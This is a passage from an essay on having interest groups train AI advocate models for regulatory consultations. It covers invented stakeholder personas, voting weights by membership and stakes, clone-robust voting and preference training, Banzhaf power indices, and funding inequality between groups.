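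Some communities already build their own language technology. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, develops speech recognition for Māori people, and Masakhane, a grassroots community, develops AI for African languages. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel et al., 2026) gives both as alternatives to models from a few large companies, which may have little commercial interest in representing people's identities accurately.

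These projects are good evidence that a community can build its own technology without waiting for a large company. But disagreement within the group is probably a bigger problem for an advocate model than for speech recognition. Speakers of a language mostly agree that speech recognition should write down what they said, while farmers disagree about what their model should say. Owning the model doesn't settle whose view it should take.

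A group can also supply data without controlling the model. Teleki and colleagues mention that the Mozilla Data Collective now lets communities get paid for their data. The money could help a poor patients' association, but a developer that bought its helpline transcripts might still decide what the model argued. Teleki and colleagues also discuss "diversity-washing", in which superficial efforts at inclusion hide inequality or bypass a community's consent.

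Members need a way to object after the model is in use. Few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written, so the union shouldn't rely on members to complain unprompted. It could send a few of the model's recent answers to a different random sample of members each month. If many members objected to an answer, the union could correct the model or attach their dissent to its submission. Similarly, US law lets any member of a negotiating committee add material to the committee's report.

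Withdrawing is harder. If a farmer withdraws a recording of their helpline call, the union can immediately delete it from the documents its model searches. But if the union also fine-tuned the model on the call, it would have to retrain the model without it, and the regulator would have to replace the old version. A whole group can leave more easily under a design like FlexOlmo, where the operator only has to delete the group's module. Neither kind of withdrawal would undo a rule the regulator had already made.

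Members who disagree with the whole model may want to leave and form their own group, as the organic farmers do. If the regulator allows this, the union's leaders have a reason to listen to minorities. But if leaving is too easy, the losing side of every conference vote could split off and train another model.

### Speaking for people who aren't there

Generating the missing groups' views would be much easier than organising the groups. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in *The Empty Chair*, at a three-day student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates were not chosen at random, and most already cared about the subject. In small groups, they used a tool that transcribed their discussion and had GPT-4o invent three people whose perspectives were missing, such as the owner of a small local business or a member of the university's maintenance staff. The delegates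 could then read what each invented person disagreed with, thought was missing from the discussion and might ask an expert.

The delegates liked the tool, especially as a way to start discussion about missing perspectives. Two groups proposed questions about small businesses that closely followed ones the tool had written. But they didn't use most of its questions, and some delegates found them too general or repetitive. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly. They had taken part in other discussions in between, though, and there was no comparison group, so the tool may not have caused the change.

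One delegate worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy also warn that organisations might make less effort to recruit real participants. They acknowledge that they didn't ask business owners or university staff whether the invented people represented them well. Some of those staff worked on the same campus, so the assembly could have invited them.

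An invented farmhand would be even riskier in the regulator's pool, because the model would influence a rule instead of just prompting a discussion. Real farmhands would have no chance to correct it, and the regulator might believe it had already heard from them. The tool would be more useful before the consultation starts, when a convener could use it to list people who might be missing, then find some of them and ask what they want.

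## How much weight each group's model gets

Once the regulator knows which groups will have a model, it has to decide how much each model counts. On some questions the weights hardly matter. In the earlier example, where the three groups want the chatbot to state a dose in 70%, 60% and 40% of borderline cases, the average is 57% with equal weights and 60% with weights proportional to membership.

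Weights matter more when a small group disagrees with both of the others. Suppose a rule limits how many days a company may keep records of conversations, which the police could ask to see. The civil-liberties group wants 0 days, the union would accept 60, and the association wants 90 so that doctors can trace bad advice. In the table, a group's stake is how much the rule affects each member, and the last two rows use invented estimates of it.

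| Weighting rule | Union | Patients' association | Civil-liberties group | Average (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50 |
| Membership | 66% | 33% | 1% | 69 |
| Membership, with a 20% minimum | 53% | 27% | 20% | 56 |
| Membership × stake (20 times higher for civil-liberties members) | 56% | 28% | 17% | 58 |
| Membership × stake (100 times higher) | 33% | 17% | 50% | 35 |

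### Equal weights, membership and minimums

Equal weights stop a large organisation from overriding a small one, but they give each of the civil-liberties group's 3,000 members 67 times as much influence as each of the union's 200,000. Weighting by membership removes that difference but leaves the civil-liberties group with almost no effect on the result. If it changed its answer from 0 days to 90, the average would rise by less than one day.

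Weighting models by membership also causes a problem if a model gives only its group's majority view. The union's model argues for doses, and its weight includes the 80,000 members who would prefer a referral. Those members would help their own side by leaving the union. *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* argues that weighting representatives by population violates intuitive conditions such as participation, which roughly means that taking part shouldn't make the result worse for you. A model that reported the split would avoid this problem.

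A guaranteed minimum gives a small group some influence, but the figure is arbitrary, and at most five groups can have a minimum of 20%. A veto is stronger, but a group can only use it to block changes. If the law now lets companies keep records for a year and the civil-liberties group vetoes a 56-day limit, companies can still keep them for a year.

### Weighting by stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. By stakes they mean effects on people's interests, so strong feelings aren't enough. They accept equal votes in general elections, where stakes are roughly equal. Where stakes are clearly unequal, they think equal votes show too little respect for the people most affected, because others with little at stake can overrule them.

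*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) uses a plan for taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to illustrate the problem with counting every vote equally. Suppose 10% of residents are renters who would each gain 100 points from the plan, and 90% are homeowners who would each be 1 point better off without it. In a town of 100 people, the plan loses by 90 votes to 10, although it is worth 1,000 points to the renters and rejecting it is worth only 90 to the homeowners. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the plan wins by 1,000 to 90.

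Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. If each person's weight equals how much a choice between two options affects their interests, and everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger total. Their total counts gains for worse-off people more. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, reject that adjustment and would consider only how much the decision affects each person. If a farmhand and a landowner stood to lose equally from police access, Angell and Huseby would give them equal votes, while Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the farmhand more.

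Some philosophers object that unequal votes put some citizens above others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people can still relate as equals if each person's vote is weighted by how much they have at stake. This reply is more convincing if the weights change from question to question, so that no group always outranks the others.

Measuring a group's stakes is harder than justifying the use of stakes to set its weight. Many members of the civil-liberties group may be lawyers whom the police would never investigate, while the people most at risk could be farmhands without work permits, who may belong to none of the organisations. The regulator would have to decide whether the group's weight should reflect the stakes of its members or of the people it defends. It would also need a rough figure, and raising that figure from 20 to 100 in the table cuts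 the average from 58 days to 35.

Flanigan and colleagues show that even rough estimates of stakes can help. Without information about stakes, no voting rule that always picks a definite winner can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible total welfare. If votes are weighted by accurate stakes, choosing the option with the most first-place votes guarantees at least 1/*m* of that welfare when there are *m* options, or a third with three options. No other such rule can guarantee more. Errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee in proportion to their size.

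For cases where nobody can agree on the stakes, Flanigan and colleagues suggest giving voters a fixed amount of voting power to divide among several issues. Suppose each organisation has 100 points to divide between the two questions. The civil-liberties group puts 90 on records, the association 30 and the union 20, and each puts the rest on doses. The average for records falls from 50 days under equal weights to 28, while the average for doses barely changes, from 57% to 56%.

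This result seems good for everyone, assuming the organisations spend their points honestly. A group that expected to win on doses anyway could put all its points on records. Equal budgets are also fair only if the groups have about the same amount at stake overall, and the guarantee that Flanigan and colleagues prove gets weaker as their total stakes diverge.

### Entering the same group twice

If three groups each enter one model and all models are weighted equally, a group can raise its share from a third to a half by entering a second copy of its model. If the civil-liberties group did this, the average would fall from 50 days to 37.5. A third copy would lower it to 30.

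Taking the median stops a group from gaining by exaggerating, but a group can still gain by entering extra copies of its model. The median of 0, 60 and 90 is 60. If the civil-liberties group, whose model answered 0, enters two extra copies, the answers become 0, 0, 0, 60 and 90, and the median falls to 0.

Weighting groups by membership removes the gain from splitting. Two civil-liberties groups with 1,500 members each have the same total weight as one group of 3,000. The 12,000 organic farmers could leave the union without changing the farmers' total weight, so the regulator could recognise them without rewarding the split. But a guaranteed minimum brings back the incentive to split, because two small groups guaranteed 20% each would have 40% between them.

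The regulator would then have to verify membership, since groups gain by overstating their size. People who belong to several groups would still count more than once unless they chose one group to represent them.

### Copies among the answers

If the groups' models propose draft rules and then vote on them, groups can also copy drafts instead of models. Tideman (1987) opens *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with an example from his childhood. At age 12, when he was running for class treasurer against Michelle, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split the vote. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

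Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from a set of them never changes whether the winner comes from that set or whether any particular candidate outside it wins.

The Borda count fails this test in the opposite way, by rewarding the side with more clones. Suppose three voters prefer a stated dose to a referral and two prefer the referral. The dose wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then proposes "a referral with a telephone number", which everybody ranks just below the plain referral. The dose now gets 2 points from each of its three supporters, for a total of 6. The plain referral gets 2 points from each of its two supporters and 1 from each of the other three voters, so it wins with 7.

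This matters for AI because standard preference training ranks answers much as a Borda count would, and language models produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) therefore sets a stricter condition than Tideman's. Adding an answer very similar to an existing one should hardly change the rewards of the original answers, and the two similar answers should get almost the same reward. Standard preference training also fails this condition.

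| Rule | Exact copies of an answer | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Most first-place votes, approval voting, Borda count, standard preference training | Fails | Fails |
| Instant runoff, ranked pairs, Schulze | Passes | Fails in general with four or more candidates |
| Maximal lotteries | Passes | Fails |
| Preference training weighted by uniqueness | Passes | Passes, for a given measure of similarity |

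Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. It is safe from exact clones because when one clone is eliminated, its votes go to a remaining clone. Ranked pairs accepts the majority's preference between each pair of candidates, starting with the largest margin, and skips any preference that would create a cycle. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, are also safe from exact clones. But Habermolt starts every new statement in the middle of the rankings, so a copy could begin far from the original, and the guarantee wouldn't apply until the agents had reranked it.

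Exact clones are rare among real candidates. Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that with four or more candidates, all three rules can fail however few voters separate the two near-clones. In Scottish local elections, small deliberation experiments and figure-skating competitions, however, removing one of two similar candidates was less likely to change the outcome the closer they were to being exact clones, especially under the three rules.

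A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers can beat it on average in head-to-head votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that adding even an almost identical copy of an answer can change those probabilities.

Procaccia and colleagues solve the problem by giving answers less weight in training when they are close to other answers. They treat each answer as a point in a space and weight it by the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer. In one example, three answers at the corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added beside it, the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its near-copy together get the remaining 0.42.

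Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, with GPT-4o-mini playing annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-copies, standard training gave the highest reward to art instead of romance, while the weighted version's rewards hardly changed. The test used a single question and no human annotators, and they don't claim it shows how common the problem is.

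Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" may be close in wording, but a patients' association is unlikely to consider them near-copies.

None of the rules in the table stops a group from entering its model twice, because the second model counts as another voter, not another answer. The regulator could try weighting the models by uniqueness. Using the weights of Procaccia and colleagues would be risky, since in the square example the near-copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025. A rival could submit a model almost identical to the union's, but slightly closer to the other groups, and take nearly all of the union's weight.

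Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the earlier weights because very similar items can get very different shares. They construct weights that are nearly equal for near-copies and hardly change for distant items when a copy is added. They designed these weights for combining AI benchmarks, where it is acceptable for two similar tests to split the weight of one.

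Similarity weights give less weight to models that resemble each other, and people mind being penalised for agreeing. If the union and the organic farmers sincerely agree about doses, their models will look like copies and both groups will lose weight. Models might also look alike only because they share a base model. Similarity weights therefore seem suitable for answers, but checking who belongs to each group is a better defence against copied models.

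### Weight is not power

A group with 1% of the weight has 1% of the influence in a weighted average, but in a vote its influence depends on how often it can change the result. The Banzhaf index measures this by counting, for each group, the winning coalitions that would lose without it.

The three parties in the Flemish simulation held 35, 19 and 16 seats. If they voted only among themselves, a majority would be 36 of the 70.

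| Winning coalition | Seats | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA and CD&V | 54 | N-VA, CD&V |
| N-VA and Open Vld | 51 | N-VA, Open Vld |
| All three | 70 | N-VA |

CD&V and Open Vld together have 35 seats, one too few. N-VA is therefore critical three times out of five, and the others once each. This gives N-VA 60% of the power and the others 20% each, even though CD&V has three more seats than Open Vld.

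The result depends heavily on the majority required. In the full Flemish Parliament, a majority is 63 of 124 seats, so the coalition needed all three parties to pass anything without outside help. Each party could therefore block the coalition, which gives each a third of the power within it. Van Mulders and colleagues gave their broker the parties' Banzhaf indices, but the measured influence of 40%, 32% and 28% was closer to equal thirds than to 60%, 20% and 20%.

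Under membership weights and simple majority voting, the union would have all the power in the medical consultation, because it has 200,000 of the 303,000 votes. If the threshold were two thirds of the votes, or 202,000, the union would need the support of either of the other two groups. The index would again be 60%, 20% and 20%, so the civil-liberties group, with 1% of the weight, would have as much power as the patients' association, with 33%. Raising the threshold to 70% would reduce the civil-liberties group's power to zero. The regulator should therefore calculate the index before it announces the weights and the majority required.

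The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Some theorists have used the same assumption to argue that a group's weight should be proportional to the square root of its size. If members vote by coin toss, large groups often split almost evenly, so one member's chance of deciding the group's position falls only with the square root of the group's size. Members of large groups would then have too much influence if weights were proportional to group size.

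*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption on US and European elections and rejected it. The chance of casting a deciding vote fell roughly in proportion to the number of voters, which makes weights proportional to population basically fair. Square-root weights would also reward groups for splitting. If the union divided into four groups of 50,000, its total weight would double.

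### When one group has more money

Equal formal weights don't give groups equal influence if one group can afford a much better model. A drug manufacturers' association could hire people to write thousands of training examples, rehearse negotiations against imitations of the other groups' models, and build its own model on the strongest base model available. A patients' association might have one volunteer and a few hundred emails. In the budget discussions, the choice of underlying model alone somewhat affected agents' influence.

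Giving the patients' association more weight wouldn't solve this. If its model mostly repeats the base model's answers, extra weight would increase the base model's influence, not the patients'.

The regulator could instead pay to run one base model and make every group use it. Van Mulders and colleagues did something similar, keeping one copy of the base model in memory and loading each party's small adapter when its turn came. They also scaled training to the length of each manifesto, so that every party's model went through its examples the same number of times. In the first stage, a party with 400 examples would get 1,000 training steps, and a party with 1,000 examples would get 2,500.

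This prevents a group from buying a stronger base or a longer training run, but the group with 1,000 examples can still teach its model more. A common base also fits some groups better than others and may give every model the same bias. Letting groups choose from two or three approved models of similar ability would reduce that risk, but the regulator could no longer average the models' parameters.

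Public funding addresses the shortage of data more directly. The regulator could pay for the same number of members' judgments in every group. Having 400 members each judge 50 pairs of answers at 50p a judgment would cost £10,000 per group. But a fixed grant for every group would reward groups for splitting, so the regulator would have to check that a new group had its own members before paying it. An independent body should hand out the money, or the civil-liberties group might hesitate to criticise the ministry that funds it.

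Funding sets a minimum, but the manufacturers could still spend far more. A spending cap would be hard to enforce, because organisations also collect useful data in their ordinary work, as the union does through its helpline. The regulator could at least measure the advantage by retraining every group's model on the same base with an equal number of randomly chosen examples, then running the combiner again. If the rules moved away from what the manufacturers wanted, their extra resources had probably given them more influence.
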